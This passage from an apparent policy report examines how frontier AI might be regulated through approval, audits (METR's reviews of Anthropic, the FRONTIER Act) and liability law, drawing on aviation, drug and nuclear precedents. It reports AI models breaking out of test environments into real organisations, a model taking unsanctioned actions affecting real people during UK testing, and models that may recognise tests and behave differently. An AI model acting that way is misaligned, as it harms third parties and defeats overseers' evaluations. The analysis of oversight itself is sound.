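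The EU puts more of the work on the company but does not make it wait for permission. The provider decides whether its own model is safe enough to release, and the AI Office has to find any fault afterwards. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, and must evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Under the voluntary code of practice, they send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. Herbosch notes that the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code.

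### What Anthropic's chief executive wants

Dario Amodei (2026) goes further than most of these proposals. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and says governments should block or reverse their release if they fail safety standards. He explains that Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a premature law might have tested for the wrong ones.

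The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious about who decides. It covers four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. An agency could fine a developer, stop it deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One option, meant to prevent abuse, would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk. Officials could not then act on their own doubts if a properly conducted evaluation had found no significant risk, so the evaluator would in effect hold the veto.

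In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejected a general pause but set out five principles for a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the main ones. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test every frontier model. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". The government would have to follow a defined process, to avoid what Amodei called "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

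This is a veto, since the government would have to find the risk unacceptable. The government could use it much more easily than the veto in the bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which required an imminent catastrophe. Large developers may benefit from such rules, because they can afford tests that a new competitor cannot. Anthropic's June framework reduces that problem by exempting developers with less than $500 million in annual AI revenue, unless they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

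### Why an AI test proves less than a clinical trial

A drug trial has an agreed endpoint, such as patient survival, that decides whether the drug has worked. AI testers can't run a trial in which the outcome is a catastrophe, so they measure abilities that might predict one, such as answering questions about viruses or breaking into a practice network.

Indirect measures can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial that measured deaths, 56 of 730 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 given a placebo. Training an AI model to do well on a safety test could likewise improve its score without making it safer. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

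Some AI harms have a clear endpoint that a test can measure. A tester could have given Grok photographs of people and counted how often it edited them to appear undressed. A regulator could measure how often a companion chatbot replied dangerously to simulated users who talked about suicide. Approval might therefore work better for these products than for frontier models, although most current proposals are about frontier models.

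Trials also need a fixed product, but developers often change a model's weights, instructions or safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It suggests that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change.

A model can become more capable even if its weights stay the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how users can get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers, or connecting it to tools and a memory. In the paper's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might then match one trained with 10^26. The EU presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 operations, so it could miss the model trained with 10^24.

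The FDA has a partial answer for medical devices that contain AI. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to get advance approval for a plan that specifies which changes it will make and how it will test each one. Changes within the plan need no new application. An AI regulator could approve plans for routine updates in the same way and require a new test for major ones, such as giving a model control of a computer for the first time.

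Finally, a drug trial recruits people like those who will take the drug, and the label tells doctors which patients the drug is for. A general-purpose AI model has no defined group of users. Hundreds of millions of people may use it for purposes its testers never considered, and some will try to get around its safeguards. If one conversation in a million leads to a serious failure, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 failures daily.

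Releasing a model in stages helps show whether it is safe. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners, much as a drug company starts with a small phase 1 trial. A regulator could require several such stages and set in advance the highest failure rate allowed for moving to the next. Staged release does not help with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them, so the case for requiring approval before release is strongest for the most dangerous open-weight models.

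### Harm before release

A rule about release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Compulsory testing could make such accidents more common. Testers often reduce a model's usual refusals and ask it to attack something, so a law that requires more of these tests should also set rules for running them safely.

After American doctors handed out thalidomide tablets as research, drug regulators responded by regulating the tests themselves, but testing still wasn't safe. In London in 2006, six healthy men suffered organ failure, though all survived, after taking an experimental antibody called TGN1412 in a trial the British regulator had authorised. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. The researchers had dosed the men only minutes apart, too soon to see how the first man reacted. An official inquiry later recommended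 leaving time between doses for the first few volunteers.

An AI developer could follow a similar rule by running one agent in a sealed environment before running hundreds. The developer would also have to show beforehand that the environment had no route to the internet, a check that would have exposed the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's three break-ins. A single developer may run more than 100,000 tests, too many for an agency to approve individually. The agency could instead license the test facility and inspect it without warning, as governments do with laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

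Amodei's November proposal would partly do this. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They might also have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for this research, according to Stanton. Two weeks is enough to find an obvious problem, but METR thought fully investigating a single incident could take months.

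## Choosing who does the testing

When a rule requires evidence of safety, someone has to run the tests and judge the results. The company can do this itself, or a regulator can authorise some of the company's employees to check the product on the regulator's behalf. A private auditor or a public body can also do it.

| Arrangement | Who pays the tester | What the tester sees | Whom victims can sue | What keeps the tester independent |
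| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company tests itself | The company | Anything it chooses to look at | The company | Very little, apart from whistleblowers and the fear of lawsuits |
| The regulator delegates to company staff | The company, through their salaries | Nearly everything, from the inside | The company, but rarely the regulator | The regulator's power to choose, supervise and remove them |
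| A private auditor tests | Usually the company | Whatever the law or the contract allows | The company, and often the auditor | Conflict-of-interest rules, licences and reputation |
| A public body tests | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Whatever the law compels or the company offers | The company, but rarely the public body | Public funding and a statute, if it has one |

AI companies mostly test their own systems. Even the EU's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems do their own assessments. This is quick, and the company knows its product best, but it also decides what counts as passing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which covers the Claude family of models.

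Having to show evidence to an outsider can make a company's own checks more thorough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search behind the company's July announcement missed a fourth break-in that happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

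### How Boeing's own staff checked the 737 MAX

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to do certification work for decades. It used to appoint individual engineers, who drew a salary from the company but answered to the FAA for this work. In 2009 Boeing joined a system that let it choose and manage these engineers itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees did the work, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. Early in the 737 MAX programme the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

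Boeing added the flight-control software MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. The first version activated only when both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were high, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time.

Test flights in 2016 showed a similar handling problem at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. The new version could activate without the high g-force and could move the tail by 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two sensors for the wing's angle, but MCAS read only one on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

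Boeing had rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and the rules allowed a system with that rating to depend on one sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. In a 2012 Boeing simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found that some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this result and did not tell the agency.

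The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew about the low-speed version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the group that set pilot training did not. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training group to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed, believing that the system worked only in rare high-speed conditions. (A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022.) Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required it.

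In both crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people. Delegation contributed because the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of them said they perceived undue pressure. But the FAA also made mistakes, such as letting the MAX keep flying after the first crash.

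### The 2020 reforms and the case for delegation

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- the FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act for it, and can fine a company that interferes with their work;
- manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command;
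- the FAA cannot delegate checks on new or critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, such as how fast pilots will react;
- manufacturers' employees have legal protection if they report a safety problem.

An expert panel set up by the law reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against the authorised employees, but could still do so through pay and layoff decisions. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new MAX aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA's own inspectors taking alternate weeks. This lets the agency keep comparing Boeing's checks with its own.

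The main argument for delegation is practical. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' engineers also understand the designs better than most officials could. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and should continue.

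Accidents also fell over a long period of delegation. From March 2009 to the end of 2024, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person. Better engines, cockpit warnings and pilot training explain much of that, so the record is evidence only that flying can be very safe under delegation. The record also excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

Delegation would suit frontier AI less well. It works for routine checks that the regulator understands well enough to supervise, and few checks on a frontier model are routine. Before delegating, a government would need staff who could tell which parts of a new model were novel and test those parts themselves.

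### What changes when auditors don't depend on the client

Even an outside auditor has a reason to please the company it audits if that company chooses and pays it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with the potential to pollute heavily had to hire a private firm of their choice for a yearly environmental audit.

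For two years the experiment left 240 factories under that system and put 233 others, chosen at random, under a new one. In the new system:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

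Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which poor equipment would not easily explain. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by a modest average of about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

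The random assignment of factories makes this unusually strong evidence that dependence on the client corrupts audits. It doesn't show which change had the most effect, because the auditors faced them all at once. The cuts in pollution probably also depended on the regulator's power to close a factory. AI tests are harder to check than smoke measurements, which an engineer can repeat in an afternoon, because two competent testers may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

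### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. The law, SB 315, requires each developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A compliance audit can show that a company broke its safety promises, but not whether those promises were strong enough.

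The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, tries to cover both. The bill, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require a yearly audit of any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and had revenue above $50 million. The audit would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework. Developers with $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The verifier would look at models used internally as well as those on sale.

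Verifiers would have a right of access to systems, staff and unredacted records, and would have to report any limits on that access. At least every six months, they would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so that the company could not soften it first. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

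The bill counts safeguards as "adequate" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A safety auditor would therefore have to forecast the model's benefits, and most of the available forecasts would come from the company selling it.

OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in September, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing into law technical standards that would soon be out of date. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this model of verification, also supports the bill and says it takes no corporate donations.

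Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the bill lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The criticism about records has some force, because the bill's retention rules cover audit reports and supporting material, and verifiers can't check logs that were never kept. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed an earlier draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

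The Gujarat experiment supports Germer's complaint about independence. Under the bill, the developer would choose its own auditor and verifier. The bill forbids the developer to make an auditor's pay depend on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract would still have a reason to please the client. The bill leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Commerce Department.

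It would help if the department could order a further assessment to check a verifier's findings, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. It would also help if the department had to revoke a verifier's licence when models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Assigning verifiers at random, with developers' fees going into a common fund, would be a stronger safeguard, but there are currently too few competent verifiers for this.

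Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue a verifier. They would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and a verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. This would weaken one of the few pressures on an auditor that don't come from its client, although the bill's supporters can reasonably say that no small organisation would take the job if one mistake could cost it billions.

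The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the silicone. In 2021 French appeal courts held the certifier liable to victims. Making AI verifiers liable for damages up to a cap would keep some of that legal pressure on them without threatening to bankrupt them.

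The bill would also override the Illinois audits, as well as the main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one with capacity to take clients. Congress could avoid a gap in auditing by letting the state audits continue until the federal ones began.

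### What METR could see at Anthropic, and what it could publish

No law required METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, the closest outside look so far at a frontier developer's safety case. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

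On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

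Anthropic's internal version of the report included examples, withheld from the public, that led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way of knowing it.

The review was shallow by design. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they assessed Anthropic's account of the evidence rather than the evidence itself. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

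From 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its systems as its own risk team had. It gave up its veto over their risk analysis but kept the right to redact non-public information. The deeper access affected what METR found. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

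Yet outsiders can check less of this work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did not want to help rival developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. But readers have to trust that the evidence supports those conclusions, even though METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with the full text could check this for them.

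SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

METR's published criticism of its hosts is some evidence against the charge that it goes easy on them. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors report to an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

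### The UK's public tester

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, so AI companies don't pay for its tests, but it depends on them for access. A developer that disliked its findings could withhold its next model. The government had promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. A statute would help most if it gave the institute the right to test models and publish its conclusions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants decisions about acceptable risk to stay with ministers, who answer to Parliament.

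A public tester can also cause harm. When the institute tested Mythos 5, it deliberately gave the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute disclosed the incident itself in August and no longer allows internet access by default, but a law that gives a public body the right to test dangerous models should also establish who inspects its laboratory.

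More public testing does not always improve safety. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2018) roughly doubled the number of government inspections at randomly chosen factories, but average pollution hardly changed. Inspectors already knew where to find the worst offenders, and the extra visits mostly uncovered small violations that the regulator did not punish.

### A checklist for judging an audit

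Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at METR, propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. The first matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. An official reading an audit can get a rough idea of its quality by asking:

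- **Who chose the tester, and who can replace it?** It is a bad sign if the company can shop around for a friendlier one.
- **Does the tester hope for more work from the company?** A ban on paying for a good result is not enough. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that evaluators have proposed their own minimum conditions on access, pay and when to step aside. Brundage and colleagues would add a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers.
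- **Did the tester judge whether the safeguards were good enough?** Some audits check only whether the company followed its own policy.
- **Could the tester search for evidence itself?** It should be able to run the model, read complete logs and interview staff without managers choosing what it sees.
- **Did the audit cover models that only the company's staff use?** The worst incidents of 2026 began with them.
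- **What did the company remove from the public version?** The tester should say whether its conclusions depend on the missing parts, and a public authority should be able to read them.
- **Has anyone independent repeated part of the work?** Auditors in Gujarat became far more honest when they knew that someone might.
- **What happens if the answer is bad?** Someone other than the company needs the power to delay the model or order a fix.

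## Making companies pay for harm

Even good tests and audits will miss some dangers, and someone then has to pay for the harm. Liability law lets victims claim compensation, called damages, from the company responsible. Unlike fines, damages go to the people harmed, who can sue without waiting for an agency to act. The risk of paying damages should also make companies more careful, but only if they expect victims to sue and win, and have enough money to pay.

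### Negligence, strict liability and the alternatives

A company is liable for negligence if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who is strictly liable in many places. Governments can add compulsory insurance or a cap on liability to either rule, or replace lawsuits with a compensation fund.

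| Arrangement | What the victim has to show | Who pays | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Carelessness, harm and a causal link | The company | Courts may struggle to judge what care is reasonable in a new technology |
| Strict liability | Harm and a causal link, and usually a defect if the case is about a product | The company | Companies may abandon useful products |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the liability rule requires | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Insurers may refuse to cover a risk they cannot price |
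| Liability cap | Whatever the liability rule requires | The company up to the cap, then victims or taxpayers | The company can ignore harm above the cap |
| No-fault fund | An injury that qualifies | Usually everyone who buys or sells the product, through a levy | A careless company may pay no more than a careful one |

US courts consider common practice in negligence cases, but following it is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer could likewise be negligent for leaving a test environment connected to the internet, even if its rivals did the same.

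If courts set the standard of care correctly, negligence and strict liability give a company the same reason to take precautions, but they affect how much risky activity it does. Suppose a developer earns $3 million from each risky experiment, reasonable precautions cost $1 million, and the experiment still causes $4 million of harm on average. Under negligence, a careful developer keeps a $2 million profit and other people bear the harm. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and would lose $2 million, so it would not run the experiment. This is why courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

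### When liability works better than regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out four factors for choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983): who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation when companies understand a risk better than officials do, because it lets each company choose its own precautions. AI developers know far more than governments about how their models behave, but officials may know more about who is trying to steal or misuse the models.

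Developers' limited ability to pay is a much bigger problem. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $200 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $500 million of harm on average (0.5% of $100 billion), so it is well worth the money. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can't lose more than $10 billion. The precaution saves it only $50 million on average, so it won't spend the $200 million. Strict liability would not change its decision. Only a developer with more than $40 billion to lose would buy the precaution for financial reasons.

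Compulsory insurance could help. If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the precaution would pay for itself. This works only if insurers can check that the developer has taken the precaution and are willing to sell the policy. But insurers are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, standard US policy wordings have let them exclude claims over generative AI from general business insurance.

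Companies also take too little care if they expect to escape some lawsuits. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the break-in, which made a lawsuit unlikely. In theory, a court can correct for this by raising damages, just as a regulator can raise a fine to allow for the chance of not catching the company. However, higher damages make it even more important that the company can pay.

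A regulator needs staff every year, whereas lawsuits cost money only when harm occurs. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If compensation were the only aim, ordinary insurance would be cheaper.

For AI, these conditions favour liability for frequent, limited harms by large companies, and regulation for catastrophes. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators misjudge risks and companies escape paying some of the damages.

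### Fewer crashes after aircraft makers gained protection

Liability's effect on safety is hard to measure because a new rule can change the behaviour of manufacturers and customers at the same time. The US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 let researchers separate these effects. After a surge of lawsuits against manufacturers, often over aircraft they had built decades earlier, the Act ended most claims against them once an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats was 18 years old.

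A manufacturer can do little to change the design of an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents suddenly become less common when owners lose the right to sue, owners and pilots are probably behaving differently. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) tested this with records from 1982 to 2003. It compared aircraft on either side of the age limit, before and after the law, and adjusted for model, age and year.

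An aircraft's chance of having an accident in a given year fell by about 11% when its manufacturer gained protection from liability. A separate comparison using aircraft that turned 18 after the law passed gave almost the same result. Helland and Tabarrok also repeated the test as if the law had passed in 1987 and found no such fall, so turning 18 does not seem to make aircraft safer by itself. The final version of the study put the reduction at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

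The proposed reason is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for the consequences. The possibility of a lawsuit can matter even to a pilot who could die in a crash, because families and owners lose financially too and some flying is optional. Owners retired more of the aircraft that had lost coverage and flew the rest much less at night, so part of the benefit came from less flying. The evidence on night flights covers only about two years after the law.

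*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that liability had also made flying more dangerous by making new aircraft expensive. It reports that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. It estimates that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, and that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35%. The size of the effect on sales is debatable, because a recession and a glut of used aircraft also hurt the industry in the early 1980s.

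This does not show that protecting AI developers from lawsuits would make AI safer. Helland and Tabarrok deliberately held the manufacturer's care constant, so their study cannot show whether the threat of lawsuits had led manufacturers to build safer aircraft. The 1994 law also let people on the ground keep their right to sue. Hugging Face was in their position, since it had not chosen to run OpenAI's prototype and could not choose to run it less. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts is more like a pilot, and might supervise the agent better if it had to bear some of the losses.

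### The vaccine compensation fund

Lawsuits can also drive a useful product off the market. Between 1978 and 1981, American families filed nine suits over the DTP vaccine (diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough). By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three US manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

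Congress responded in 1986 with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which opened two years later. People with an injury must first claim against the government in a special federal court, but they do not have to show that anyone was careless. If a listed injury appears within a set time after the vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, claimants must prove that the vaccine was the cause. A tax on vaccines pays for the programme, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

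The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. It usually pays claimants' legal fees even if the claim fails, which makes it easier for poor families to find a lawyer. It has paid out more than $5 billion. But Congress left the $250,000 amounts unchanged for decades, while inflation cut their value by about two-thirds.

Claims were also supposed to be quick. The law gives the court 240 days to decide, but in 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. Congress had limited the court to eight specialist judges, and many claimants still had to argue about causation because their injuries were not on the list.

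Some funds are much less generous. Covid vaccines came under a separate emergency programme, which has a one-year filing deadline and pays nothing for legal fees or pain and suffering. By mid-2025, people had filed more than 13,000 Covid-related claims, and the programme had paid only a few dozen.

A similar fund for AI could charge developers a levy on each subscription and compensate people for listed injuries. However, a reckless developer would pay the same rate as a careful one. That matters less for vaccines, because the FDA has to approve each one before sale and can inspect the factory. No authority approves chatbots in this way, so an AI fund would need to charge developers with worse records more, or recover the compensation from negligent ones.

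### The nuclear liability cap

In 1957 American insurers would cover no more than $60 million for a reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on their liability. The Price-Anderson Act set the limit at $560 million and had the government cover the $500 million that insurers would not.

Congress later replaced most of the public money with a shared industry fund. Each site must now carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every US reactor contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything above that.

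Nuclear insurance has worked well for a small accident. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers began paying evacuated families' living expenses within days. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million.

The cost of a disaster like the one at Fukushima in 2011 would far exceed the American fund. By 2023 the Japanese government expected compensation, clean-up and decommissioning there to cost 23.4 trillion yen, or more than $150 billion. Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, but TEPCO, which ran the plant, could not pay, so the government financed the compensation and took control of the company. Removing a liability cap achieves little if the company would go bankrupt long before its liability reached the cap.

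Under the American scheme, an operator that causes an accident owes the shared fund no more per reactor than the other operators do. This gives operators a reason to watch one another, but not much extra reason to be careful themselves. They have other strong reasons to be careful, including strict licensing and the risk of losing a reactor worth billions. Capping AI developers' liability without comparable licensing would give them similar protection without one of the main safeguards that applies to nuclear operators.

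### Data-breach victims who cannot show an injury

Some victims cannot get a court to consider whether the company was careless. To sue in a US federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. Someone whose Social Security number was stolen may not suffer fraud for years, if ever. If they do, they may not be able to tell which of several breaches the thief used.

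The Supreme Court made such claims harder in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. It held that the risk of someone seeing the flag later did not entitle the other 6,332 to damages.

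Lower courts have disagreed about how much risk a data breach victim must show in order to sue. In 2015 one appeals court let customers sue the retailer Neiman Marcus after hackers exposed about 350,000 payment cards, because thieves had already used 9,200 of them. Two years later another court rejected a lawsuit by veterans whose medical information was on a stolen hospital laptop, because they could not show that anyone had misused the information.

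A legislature can make these injuries easier to value. California lets residents claim a fixed sum, originally $100 to $750, when a company's poor security leads to certain breaches. They don't have to prove a financial loss, though they still need standing in federal court. The EU's top court ruled in December 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage under the GDPR. The same problem will arise when an AI agent copies people's records, so a law on agent break-ins should specify whether those people can claim before any fraud occurs.

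### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985 and updated the rules in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. Member states must apply the new version from 9 December 2026. It states that software, including AI, is a product. Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and harmed them, but they get more help:

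- a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses;
- a court can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that it is likely;
- a company can be liable for a defect that it introduces later through an update.

A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use for work. But the company does not have to repay money that the agent loses. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

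Only individuals can claim under the new rules, and only over products that reach the market after the start date. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and a family harmed by an older chatbot could not claim because the product was released too early. The rules also exclude prototypes that a company is still testing, since these have not reached the market.

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which might have filled some of these gaps. In cases based on fault, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

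The summer's incidents revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility between the companies that build an AI system and those that use it. In an October debate, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives victims no right to compensation, so Kokalari's reply doesn't address the whole complaint.

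### Lawsuits over chatbots and agents in the United States

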